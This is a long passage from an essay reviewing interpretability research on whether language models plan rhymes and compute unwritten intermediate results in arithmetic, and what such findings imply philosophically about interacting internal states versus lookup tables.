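In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" produced a line ending in that word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", Haiku normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". One of the published "rabbit" lines ends in "a timid hare", so the feature seems to represent the animal as well as the word.

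These injections show that Haiku can build a line around a word represented at the line break, but not how often it does so without them. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, Haiku may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words.

### From "coming fight" to "morning light"

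*Verbalizable Representations* adds an example from Claude Sonnet 4.5, again using the Jacobian lens. After "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and the model completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." Gurnee and colleagues then replaced "fight" with "light". The model's next word changed from "coming" to "morning", and the line ended in "morning light".

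The swap contained no instruction to write "morning", so the model itself had to supply a word that leads up to "light", and it did so before reaching the rhyme. But the researchers made the swap at every token position, including the one where the model chose between "coming" and "morning". The result therefore shows that a word the model has yet to write can influence the one before it, but it doesn't show that the model was still using what it had represented at the line break. The position test on Haiku is better evidence for that.

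### A state that later tokens can read

In a two-hop question, the model computes the bridge entity and uses it for the same prediction. It chooses a rhyme word further in advance. At the line break, Haiku is predicting "His", the first word of "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Writing the line through to "rabbit" takes at least seven forward passes, one for each word.

The plan can persist through those passes because attention never draws on later positions, so nothing the model writes after the line break can change the activations there. In practice, the program running the model usually saves the keys and values from earlier positions to avoid recomputing them. When the model is about to write "like", an attention head at "was" can copy information about "rabbit" from the line break and combine it with the words written so far.

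An attention head reads other positions at its own depth in the network, so if the model works out a rhyme word halfway through its layers at the line break, later tokens can use that word only from about the same depth onward. Each later token still goes through the remaining layers itself and can use the plan again there.

A single forward pass is enough to compute the planned word without writing out intermediate steps, but the word influences several later predictions. If the program did not save activations between passes, each new pass would have to process the whole text again, computing "rabbit" at the line break and using it later in the same pass. The activations would be the same either way, and the plan would be carried in them rather than in text.

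Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, caught two attention heads doing this kind of reading in Google's Gemma2 9B. They gave the model the following text:

> The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick
> And stood for years, enduring

The model favoured "every trick" as the ending. At the line break, in layer 27, the researchers added a steering vector, the average difference between activations for lines rhyming in "-ain" and lines rhyming in "-ick". The model now favoured "sun and rain", so the edit had also led it to choose "sun", two words before the rhyme.

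Next, they ran the model without steering and changed only the outputs of two heads, in layers 30 and 31, to their values under steering. The score of "sun" minus the score of "every" was −2.6 normally, 5.48 with steering and 4.61 with only the heads changed. The heads therefore accounted for (4.61 + 2.6) / (5.48 + 2.6), or 89%, of the effect. In three other couplets they accounted for 59% to 93%.

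At every token of the second line, these heads attend to the last word of the first line and to the line break. The stored rhyme is therefore available throughout the second line, but the heads usually affect the next word only towards the end.

### Writing towards a word

A model can rhyme without a plan if it attends to "night" when it predicts the last word. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, therefore set two conditions. In forward planning, a representation of a future word causes the model to produce that word later. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to write a context that suits the word. They illustrate the difference with "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model might represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and erasing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin", which would be evidence of forward planning.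 It would be backward planning only if the representation also helped to cause "is", which is unlikely because "is" would come next whatever the capital.

They first tested planning one word ahead. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "an" because the next word is "accountant". They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always chose "a", while the largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Suppressing features for the planned word lowered accuracy on the "an" cases, and amplifying those features raised it, including in the 4 and 8 billion parameter models, which often failed. Neither change had much effect on cases that needed "a", which the models choose by default.

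Hanna and Ameisen tested whether "accountant" promotes "an" simply because the directions for the two words overlap. They amplified the feature for the planned word while freezing the model's other features. This made the effect on "an" much weaker, so most of it must pass through the other features, such as those for saying "a" or "an".

Couplets gave a different result. The researchers steered the models by replacing the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those from another couplet. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of around 60% for the largest. This meets the condition for forward planning. To test backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from both the original second line and the steered one, and had the steered model finish each. It was about equally likely to produce the new rhyme after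 either, so the words written under steering, though different, didn't lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original words.

The attribution graphs suggested a simpler method. Partway through the second line, features that represent nearing the end of a line of poetry become active. They make the model attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound. The largest model sometimes had features for a particular upcoming word, such as "night" before it wrote "in the night", but these seem to be used to plan a short phrase rather than a whole line.

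Maar and colleagues are more confident that even small models plan. They steered 23 open models, ranging from 1 to 32 billion parameters, by changing the activation at a single token. After a first line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards the "-ight" rhyme, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

They then deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model finish the second line. In every model, the new last word fit the original rhyme more often than chance. Steered lines led to the steered rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to their own rhyme. They conclude that implicit planning is universal among language models with at least 1 billion parameters.

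The two studies cover some of the same models, so their disagreement is partly about what counts as planning. A line passes Maar and colleagues' test if it makes the rhyme more likely than chance, and one word near the end, such as "golden" before "light", could be enough. The subject of the line might help too, since a line about the moon makes "light" or "night" more likely even if the model had not chosen a rhyme in advance. Hanna and Ameisen ask whether the steered line leads up to the new rhyme better than the original line does. Both studies found that planning increases with model size, and neither shows a small model composing a whole line around its last word.

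### Models that improvise

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, tried the carrot couplet on Gemma-2-2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted a feature as planning only if it promoted a future word and suppressing it early changed the next word, changed at least one word in between and removed the future word from the output. No feature met these criteria. Features for sounds such as "et" and for compulsion ("had to", "must") contributed to "habit", but features that promoted the word itself mattered only when the model was about to write it. Their working hypothesis is that Gemma improvised the rhyme.

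The same model does seem to plan in some programming tasks. When it had to arrange digits into the largest possible number, it began its answer with "digits", which set up a call to "sort". A feature for "sort" was already active before the model wrote "digits". Suppressing that feature made the model begin with "max_num =" instead and write a program that failed its tests. Nainani and colleagues found that the model varied between planning and improvisation across tasks, and even from one token to the next.

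*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) repeated the Haiku experiments on open models with cross-layer transcoders. Steering at the line break never changed the rhyme, at any strength, in 8,640 lines. The same directions did change it when applied where the model produced the rhyme word. The study concludes that these models choose the rhyme word as they write it.

This also makes one part of the evidence from Haiku less distinctive. Steering worked at only one position in the open models too, but that position was the same for any direction that promotes a word. A sharp effect at one token is therefore not enough to show that a model stores a plan there. In Haiku, though, the effective token was at the start of the line, and steering there changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. *Planning or Improvisation?* estimates that Haiku is a hundred to a thousand times the size of the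 models it tested, and acknowledges that its features may have missed a more abstract plan.

### The last word or the line break

Size is not the whole explanation. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme much better from activations at the line break than from those at the first word of the next line. Ma and Rui then tested whether the models use this information by copying activations from a prompt whose first line ended in a different rhyme. The table gives the share of second lines that took the new rhyme when the researchers replaced the activations at every layer for one token.

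| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Qwen and Llama apparently keep attending to the last word of the first line and don't use the information that the probe can decode at the line break. This is consistent with Nanda's failure to reproduce the rhyme-planning result on a newer Qwen model. Only the larger Gemma model behaves like Haiku, even though it is less than half the size of the Llama model.

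In Gemma-3 27B, information about the rhyme moves from the last word of the first line to the line break at around layer 30. Replacing the activation at the last word changes the rhyme in early layers, but this stops working at about the point where replacing the activation at the line break starts to work. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 move most of the information. Ma and Rui recorded what these heads would output at the line break if the last word alone were changed, then inserted those outputs into an ordinary run. The second line took the new rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% when they replaced the whole activation at the best single layer. Doing the same with randomly chosen heads had no effect.

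These figures come from only five pairs of prompts, and they measure the rhyme without checking whether the rest of the line leads up to it. The activation at the line break might encode only the required sound, and the model might choose the word later. When Maar and colleagues steered Gemma2 9B at the same token, the words before the rhyme changed too, which partly addresses this limitation. Neither study explains why Gemma uses the line break when models of similar or greater size do not.

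## Arithmetic: partial results that combine

A sum has only one right answer, and anyone can work out which partial results would help to reach it. This makes it easier to predict what should happen if a partial result changes. In verse, by contrast, many words can suitably end a line, so researchers can't say in advance which one a model should have planned.

### Two routes to 95

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers the prompt "calc: 36+59=" with 95. The attribution graph that Lindsey and colleagues built for this prompt shows groups of features working in parallel. Most people would instead add the 6 and the 9, write down 5, carry 1 and add the tens.

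One group of features estimates the size of the sum. A feature for adding a number near 57 activates a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. Another group computes the sum's last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of last digits, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

An estimate of about 92 fits 91, 94 and 95, and a last digit of 5 fits 85, 95 and 105, so only 95 fits both. Haiku doesn't need to carry, because the last digit is enough to determine the answer when the estimate is within five of the true sum. In the graph, both results also feed into a feature for sums ending in 95, so together they produce another internal state as well as an output.

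Ameisen and colleagues found that inhibiting the last-digit feature for either number suppressed the features for the digit pair, for "ends in 5" and for "ends in 95", but left "near 92" mostly intact. Inhibiting the size features did the reverse.

The changes in Haiku's answer followed a less clear pattern. With the 6 suppressed, it confidently answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and taken the last digit from 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. The researchers therefore warn against reading much into the particular digits. Still, only the last digit changed in both cases, as one would expect if Haiku computes the two digits separately.

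When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it got 95, it described the usual method of carrying the 1. The graph for the answer 95 contained the same features as before, so Haiku's description was wrong.

### Why the model needs a small table

Lindsey and colleagues call the feature for 6 and 9 a lookup-table feature. It responds when the numbers being added end in 6 and 9, and it promotes 5, the last digit of their sum. Haiku has in effect memorised the addition table for single digits.

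It might seem simpler to have one feature that detects every pair of numbers adding up to 5, but Ameisen and colleagues explain why a network can't build one in a single step. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total exceeds a threshold. Let u(a) be what the first number contributes and v(b) what the second contributes, with the threshold already subtracted. The feature has to be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, so

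u(1) + v(4) > 0 and u(2) + v(3) > 0.

Adding these together and regrouping gives

[u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)] > 0.

At least one of the brackets must be positive, so the feature will also be active for 1 + 3 or for 2 + 4, even though neither sum ends in 5. A feature for a single pair of digits avoids this problem because its threshold can be high enough that it activates only when both digits are present. The network can first detect the pairs, then use another feature to combine those whose sum ends in 5.

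So even an entry in Haiku's table depends on two internal states acting jointly. Storing every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 would take 10,000 entries, but the table of last digits needs only 100, and the estimate of the sum's size can use a much coarser table. Blockhead stores finished replies, whereas Haiku's table stores partial results such as "ends in 5", which the model must combine with an estimate to answer 36 + 59. This lookup is compatible with the interaction criterion, like those in the 2,000-entry system of cities and states, because its result interacts with another state.

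### The same feature in tables and citations

Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for 6 and 9 active in text that contains no explicit sum. In a table of astronomical measurements, each lasting 38 or 39 minutes, the feature is active where a measurement started at minute 6 and the model must predict the end, at minute 45. It is also active in a table of monthly costs that rise by $8,970 from $26,880.

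In one case, the model has to predict the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The citation doesn't say when the journal began, but the first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36). In the graph, features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0 combine with five features that the researchers recognised from simple sums.

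They then replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected because 9 + 9 ends in 8. Suppressing the original feature had only a weak direct effect on the output, but it also changed the features for the sum, which was enough to change the prediction. The model therefore uses the same small table for both written sums and dates, and in the citation one of the numbers comes from the model's memory.

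Haiku also has to avoid giving a partial result as its answer. It correctly completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. In the graph, the features for 4 + 5 promote the output "9", but they also activate later features that use 9 as an intermediate step. Features that represent the kind of expression allow this second effect. Lindsey and colleagues say this graph suggests a general strategy for reusing the same circuits.

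### Many narrow rules

Haiku's features resemble what Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues had found in the neurons of four open models (*Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, 2024). They studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J on short prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Llama 3 8B receives every number up to 1,000 as a single token rather than as separate digits.

To find the parts of the model that matter, the researchers replaced the output of one attention head or MLP at a time with its output on a different calculation, and recorded how the probabilities of the two calculations' answers changed. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and the MLPs in the middle and later layers then produce the answer. When the researchers fixed everything outside this circuit at its average value, the correct answer's score kept 96% of its normal advantage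 over its score with every component fixed at its average.

About 200 neurons in each of these MLPs, or 1.5%, were enough for correct answers. Many of them each follow a simple rule. One neuron is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it raises the scores of both the correct answer, 158, and the wrong answer 157. Other neurons respond to other patterns, and their small contributions add up to give 158 the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to rules of this kind, and they call the collection of rules a "bag of heuristics". They conclude that the models neither use a general algorithm nor memorise individual sums.

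If they are right, removing all the neurons for one rule should reduce accuracy most on calculations that fit the rule. For each rule, they tested this on 100 calculations that fit it and 100 that didn't, all of which the model had previously answered correctly. They concluded that an unordered combination of such rules explains most of the models' accuracy. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, still reports this account.

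The word "unordered" matters for the interaction criterion. If every neuron took both numbers as input and directly raised the scores of some answers, the neurons would jointly determine the output, but no partial result would cause another. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons that work this way, but they also found neurons that respond to only one of the numbers and often output information that later layers can process further. The open models therefore seem to have at least some partial results that feed into later steps, as Haiku does.

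### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, start from how a model represents numbers. They argue that three language models place each number on a helix, a curve like a spiral staircase. One component rises steadily with the number a, and the others repeat with periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)

That makes nine components. To add two numbers, the model combines their helices into the helix for the sum. Kantamneni's blog post about the paper compares this to adding angles on a clock face. On the circle with period 10, for example, 36 is at six tenths of a turn and 59 is at nine tenths. These add up to one and a half turns, the position for numbers ending in 5. On the circle with period 100, 36 and 59 add up to 0.95 of a turn, the position for 95.

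The model has to multiply to do this, because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. It can't get the result by adding separate contributions from each number, so this account also requires two internal states to act jointly. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's main example, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, use it to produce the answer.

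If the models add in this way, they should need little from their activations besides the helix. Keeping only the helix components did preserve much of the models' performance. At some layers, the nine-parameter helix for the sum also fitted the activations at the last token better than a standard statistical summary with 27 dimensions. These results are good evidence that the helix carries information the models use. The account also implies that rotating the period-10 circle by a tenth of a turn should change the last digit by one, but removing the other components doesn't test this.

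The two accounts may partly describe the same mechanism. A neuron active near the half-turn on the period-10 circle also detects numbers ending in 5. Ameisen and colleagues regard Haiku's features as essentially high- and low-precision versions of the clock method. But some important features, such as one for numbers beginning with 95, don't fit a repeating cycle, so the helix is probably not the whole explanation.

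Researchers still disagree about whether the model forms a single representation of the sum before later layers use it, or whether many neurons favour the right answer more or less independently. Even if the model does form one, the sum in these prompts is also the final answer, so a longer calculation is a better test of whether models use unwritten results as intermediate steps.

### From 21 to 42 to 49

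*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a calculation whose two intermediate results are not written out. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answers "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49, and the researchers used the Jacobian lens to look for the intermediate results, 21 and 42, and the answer, 49, at the last token of the prompt.

None of the three numbers was visible in roughly the first third of the network. They then rose together in the lens rankings until about 71% of the way through, where 21 reached first place. The number 42 reached first place about 8% of the network's depth later, and 49 did so only in the final layers.

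The order of the readouts is weak evidence by itself, since those for all three numbers began to rise together and the model could have computed the numbers partly in parallel. Gurnee and colleagues report that activation patching confirmed the order and that the depths found with the lens are the ones that matter for the calculation. A model that works in this order should answer 51 if 22 replaces 21 early enough, but still answer 49 if the replacement happens after it has computed 42, because it no longer needs 21.

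In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to evaluate 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about an old painting that hung crookedly. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed words for arithmetic, then "nine", then "seven", before the final layers switched to the next piece of the word. The numbers can't have been early signs of the next output, because the model was outputting the copied sentence. The experiment didn't test whether "nine" helped to produce "seven".

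However, swaps between number words never worked at normal strength in the same study. The work on addition gives some support to one of the researchers' two explanations, that the directions for number words may not match the representation the model uses to work with small numbers. If a model represents a number partly by its size and partly by its last digit, the direction that makes it output the number's name may miss what later layers use. Swaps between line lengths did work when the model had to report the count, so the problem doesn't affect every task involving numbers. Nanda's group also failed to reproduce the arithmetic result on Qwen, so the evidence for this sequence of partial results comes from Anthropic's models.

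### Partial results in smaller models

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) looked in smaller models for partial results that the models don't write out, and found that probes are an especially poor guide to them. Merin made ten copies of a word problem that differed only in one digit and examined the activations at the last token of the prompt. When Merin subtracted the average of the ten, a probe could usually identify the digit, with average accuracies of 79% to 88% in three models and higher in a fourth. An ordinary probe, applied to one prompt at a time, was right only 12% to 27% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

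An ordinary probe's failure to find a number is therefore weak evidence that the number is absent. A probe's success can also be misleading. Even an irrelevant number or a colour word was detectable at the last token, so a probe that seems to find a partial result may be detecting the numbers the model would use to compute it.

Merin tested several ways to tell whether a model uses an intermediate result. On questions about the capital of the country containing a given city, replacing Qwen2.5-7B's representation of the unnamed country produced the new country's capital 79 percentage points more often than replacing a random part of the activation did. At a later token, a probe could identify the country at least 92% of the time, but replacing the whole activation there had no effect. The country was readable at both positions, but the model used it only at the earlier one.

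The evidence from arithmetic was much weaker. Ouro-1.4B is a looped transformer that runs the same layers up to four times, which might give it more opportunity for hidden steps. It answered 6.5% of school mathematics problems correctly after one loop and 23% after four. Almost all the improvement came in the second loop, where the model also got better at tasks without arithmetic. Merin found a small signal for an unwritten sum or difference that followed the operation in the problem, but replacing it changed the answer in only 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for a random replacement. It is unclear whether the model uses that signal.

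Merin also used two-step problems such as b = 2 + 3, a = 1 + b, and had the model give a without writing b. An ordinary probe could read b with up to 58% accuracy at the last token of the prompt. Merin then replaced the activations at all five positions between the equation for b and the token before the answer, in every layer, with those from another problem. If the model had carried b forward through these positions, its answer should have changed to match the new b. This happened in 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs, while replacing the activations at one of the original numbers had the predicted effect in 88% to 90%.

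The model therefore doesn't seem to work out b early and carry it forward by itself, even though a probe can find it. The model could still compute b at the token just before the answer, whose activations the experiment didn't replace. That is also where Opus 4.5's partial results appeared, so Merin's finding doesn't conflict with them.

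## Do these findings show interacting internal states?

Several philosophers have used experiments like these to argue that language models are unlike Blockhead. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that models contain more sophisticated mechanisms than memorised text and statistics about which words follow one another. They accept that models use both of these to some extent, but oppose the view that models learn only such statistics and so come close to being real versions of Block's machine. They therefore think it is more useful to ask which mechanism performs a given task than what models do in general.

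### The argument in steps

None of these philosophers argues from the interaction criterion in so many words, but between them they defend most of the following argument.

1. A system that only retrieves stored outputs has no internal states that jointly cause further states in ways that fit what they represent.

2. On some tasks, a language model has internal states that carry information about something the prompt doesn't mention, such as Texas.

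3. Later layers use these states, so changing one of them changes the output as its content implies.

4. On some of these tasks, the state has its effect only in combination with another state, such as one for the request for a capital.

5. On those tasks, therefore, the model meets a condition that Blockhead fails.

The conclusion leaves open whether the model thinks.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defends steps 2 and 3. On this account, an internal state R represents a feature z if it meets four conditions. R carries information about z, the system is able to exploit that information, doing so enables behaviour related to z that survives small changes in circumstances, and R plays a causal part in producing that behaviour. Information here means mutual information,

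I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z)

where H(R) measures the uncertainty about R, and H(R | z) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows z. Information by itself is not enough. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink available at the printer's. Someone who navigates with the map uses only the information about streets, so for that person it represents the streets and not the ink.

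Millière and Buckner compare merely decodable information to the ripples from block letters thrown into a pond. Step 3 is a causal claim, and they adopt an account of causation on which X directly causes Y if some possible change to X would change Y while everything else stays fixed.

Yetman argues that models don't always rely on a stored table, citing the Othello games with a withheld opening and a 2022 colour experiment by Patel and Pavlick. Patel and Pavlick gave a language model 60 examples from one part of the spectrum, each pairing a colour name with a code for its amounts of red, green and blue, and then tested it on colours from another part. The right name was among the model's top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when they paired codes and names at random. When they rotated the whole colour space, which changed every pairing but preserved the relations between colours,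 the model scored 36%. A stored list of codes could not have helped with the rotated colours, though the result doesn't show which internal states the model used.

Yetman also treats language models as either finite-state automata without representations or something more powerful, with a memory they can write to and read from. This division seems too coarse. The 2,000-entry system of cities and states has a finite number of computational states, yet it uses the state a city is in to find the answer. It has the same computational power as a flat table but differs in how its parts are organised, which is what Chalmers's definition describes.

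Yetman's four conditions don't establish step 4, because a state that led straight to a single answer could meet all of them. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) come closer to establishing it in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. They argue that language models satisfy five conditions drawn from rival theories of mental representation. One of these, from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, is that representations must influence behaviour in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. Goldstein and Levinstein take the attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku as evidence that models compose representations into chains of reasoning. Experiments that changed one state and left the other alone are better evidence for step 4. For example, when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "say a capital" without changing "Texas", Haiku stopped naming capitals.

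### Everything has causal intermediates

A sceptic can reply that something happens inside any machine between its input and its output. The philosopher William Ramsey, whom Yetman quotes, complains that researchers count almost any causal intermediary in a neural network as a representation. He calls this "an utterly vacuous outlook".

Beckmann and Queloz add that any model that predicts a complex process well will have internal variables that correlate with the process. In one example, a 2024 study that Goldstein and Levinstein describe, Shai and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which move between unseen states and produce symbols with probabilities that depend on the current state. The transformers' residual streams came to encode how likely each hidden state was, in a geometric pattern that was sometimes fractal. This supports step 2, but such a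 variable could be present in the activations without meeting the later steps.

Beckmann and Queloz develop the objection with an analogy. A climate model may have no variable for jet streams, yet a well-informed classifier could find jet streams in its dynamics, and nobody would say that the model understands them. Perhaps the board in Othello-GPT is like that. They give three replies:

- Linear probes can read the board, so the network stores it in a simple form and not as a tangle that only a clever classifier could decode.

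- The arrangement of the probes' directions resembles the board. When Beckmann and Queloz reduced these directions to two dimensions, neighbouring squares lay next to each other in a rough grid.

- Editing the board changes which moves the network predicts.

The second reply is the weakest. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that they didn't test whether the network uses the grid, and Li and colleagues had found a fainter version of the grid even with probes trained on random projections of the moves. The first reply concerns how the network stores the board, and only the edits show that the network uses it.

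But the edits may not distinguish Othello-GPT from the climate model. If we shifted the winds in a simulated jet stream, the simulated storms would later shift too, much as real ones would. The climate model arguably has interacting states that fit what they represent. Anyone who still denies that it understands jet streams should conclude that interaction isn't sufficient for understanding, as Block did from his example of a computer that tracks every particle in a person's body. This limits what the argument proves but doesn't refute step 5.

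To meet the criterion, a state must not only be an intermediate cause but also act jointly with other states. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) report an experiment that tests this well. Gurnee and colleagues ran it after the two neuroscientists suggested adapting a test of conscious control in people. Claude read a passage that implied France through details such as croissants and the Louvre, without naming it. It then had to name either the implied country or a different one. The researchers removed the direction for "France" in some layers.

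When researchers removed the representation of France from later layers, Claude became less likely to say "France", whether the instruction was to name the country or to avoid naming it. When they removed it from earlier layers, Claude could still name France almost as well as before, but it failed to avoid the name about five times as often. So in the earlier layers, the representation helps Claude avoid saying "France" when instructed to. Its effect depends on the task, whereas a link in a simple causal chain would always push towards the same output.

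### Whose label is "Texas"?

Researchers choose the names of the states they find. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, point out that the "Texas feature" in the Dallas graph is a group of features with related contents and a similar role. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, worry that researchers project their own concepts onto a model. Othello-GPT seemed to represent the board differently depending on whether researchers probed for black and white discs or for "mine" and "yours". A probe that seems to detect truth might be detecting what experts widely believe.

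Yetman recounts that Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on the activations of a LLaMA model to tell true statements from false ones. The probes worked well on the original statements, but their accuracy collapsed on negated versions, in some cases to below chance. The probes had apparently learnt to detect something that correlated with truth only in the original statements.

A swap constrains the label much more than a probe does. If the features that Lindsey and colleagues called "California" stood for the Pacific coast, Haiku would be unlikely to answer "Sacramento" rather than "Salem". The features might still stand for something narrower, such as being governed from Sacramento. Using the same swap on several questions helps to rule this out, as when one exchange of "France" for "China" changed a model's answers about capital, language and continent. The exact content may still be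 uncertain, but the criterion can be met as long as the effects match a content that the researchers specified beforehand.

A successful swap can also mislead by opening a route that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose an activation has two parts, (u, w). The first is 1 for cities in Texas and −1 for cities in California, but no later layer reads it. The second is always 0 for cities, though if something made it −1, later layers would produce "Sacramento". A researcher examines the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, along which the two groups of cities are easy to tell apart, and moves the Dallas activation to where Californian cities lie on that line:

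(1, 0) − √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, −1)

The answer changes to "Sacramento", but in normal use neither part carries the state to the answer, because u has no effect and w never varies.

Copying the whole activation from a prompt about Oakland avoids this problem, because it gives (−1, 0) and leaves w at its usual value. This is a reason to trust Zhang and colleagues' experiments on small networks, which transplanted whole activations that didn't contain the answer. The Haiku edits are more vulnerable to the problem, because they set features to negative multiples of their usual values.

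The graph for Haiku provides separate evidence because it traces connections in an unaltered run. Researchers can also remove information by blocking a route, and a large drop in accuracy suggests that the model was relying on that route.

A related problem is that researchers who can match activations to variables however they like can find variables that the network doesn't represent. Suppose a network is a flat table, with an unrelated vector for each of the 1,000 cities. A researcher could still map every Texan city's vector to "Texas". To change Texas to California under this mapping, the researcher would replace the vector for Dallas with the one for Oakland. All 20 answers would become California's, and the network would seem to represent states, even though only the researcher's mapping groups the cities by state. Chalmers addressed much the same problem when discussing the claim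 that a rock runs every program.

The remedy is to allow only simple mappings. Yetman recommends small linear probes, reasoning that if a simple probe can use the information, the model can too. For interventions, the best protection is a single fixed change that works across many cases. In the flat table, adding the same vector to Dallas, Houston and El Paso would not turn them all into Californian cities. Nanda and colleagues' edits to Othello-GPT, which add one vector per square, are therefore safer in this respect than Li and colleagues' earlier adjustments with a nonlinear probe. The Jacobian lens is safer still, because its directions come from ordinary text rather than from the researchers' test questions.

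### One way through the layers

A forward pass runs from the first layer to the last without looping back. Dehaene and Naccache call this a key difference from the brain. In their theory, information becomes conscious when a network of long-range neurons amplifies it and makes it available to many specialised processes at once, and loops between brain areas keep it active. A transformer has no such loops and, in their words, only processes information "in a reactive mode".

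Jointly producing later states should be enough to meet the interaction criterion, though this might be a serious objection if the criterion required states to influence each other in both directions. In Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's example, two beliefs jointly produce a third without either having to change the other. A criterion that excluded this inference would exclude one of the clearest examples of thinking.

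The view that Block took from Shoemaker does sound more demanding, since it has mental states changing because of changes in one another. Even that is possible without a loop. Let a and b be two components of the residual stream, and let k be the number of the layer:

a(k+1) = f(a(k), b(k))

b(k+1) = g(a(k), b(k))

Each component helps determine the other's next value. If k counted moments in time, these equations would describe a recurrent system. Dehaene and Naccache accept that successive layers may stand in for successive moments, and they cite others who treat the two as equivalent.

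Most of the experiments show only that internal states jointly produce an output, not that they influence each other. In Haiku, suppressing the representation of "capital" left that of "Texas" largely unchanged. Othello-GPT comes closer to mutual influence, because it has a neuron whose activation depends on the discs on neighbouring squares and which changes the representations of those same squares.

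A transformer's lack of loops limits which of its states can interact. A recurrent system can use the same stored knowledge at every step, but a transformer may not be able to. For example, Zhang and colleagues' network could use some facts only as a first hop. It would be odd if a person could combine a belief with others only when it came first in a chain of reasoning.

Attention partly makes up for the lack of sustained activity, because later tokens can draw on what the model computed at earlier ones. Dehaene and Naccache had suggested testing whether Claude can retain information over a delay, which they think requires conscious access in animals. In a preliminary version of this test, the first word of a sequence determined the last (for example, sequences that began with "violin" ended with "river"). Removing the active lens directions made Claude worse at supplying the last word when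 other words came in between, but not when the two were adjacent. Claude therefore seems to use these representations to carry information across the intervening words, though nothing has to stay active in the meantime, unlike in a brain.

Dehaene and Naccache also count it as a loop when a model writes text and then reads it back. This loop can't support claims about a single pass, but it matters for comparisons with thoughts that follow one another over time.

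### Shortcuts beside composed routes

Haiku connects Dallas to Austin both through Texas and directly. Queloz and Beckmann think this is typical. They use the term "polyphony" for many mechanisms of uneven quality contributing to a single output. They compare a model to a jury that sits for several days, with new jurors each morning who can learn of earlier work only from notes left on a table. Some jurors are experts and others rely on crude clues, but the jury has to give one verdict.

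They distinguish mechanisms that work together but are each insufficient from sets of mechanisms that can each do the whole job. Haiku's addition of 36 and 59 is an example of the first. As an example of the second, they cite a 2026 study in which Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 for a small set of connections that could perform a task with everything else masked. Chen's team repeated the search twenty times, discouraging the reuse of connections, and found several adequate sets with little overlap.

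On this basis, Queloz and Beckmann warn against inferring that a model lacks understanding whenever a known good circuit is inactive, since another circuit may be performing the task. They also warn against inferring a lack of understanding from the use of a crude heuristic. Haiku's estimate of a sum, for example, is crude but contributes to an exact answer.

The second warning applies directly to the interaction criterion, because heuristics that combine in this way are interacting states. The first applies only in part, because Queloz and Beckmann need only a reliable circuit, while the criterion also depends on whether the circuit that produces the answer has states that act on one another. If the direct link from Dallas to Austin produced an answer by itself, that answer would come from something like a lookup, even if the Texas route worked well on other occasions.

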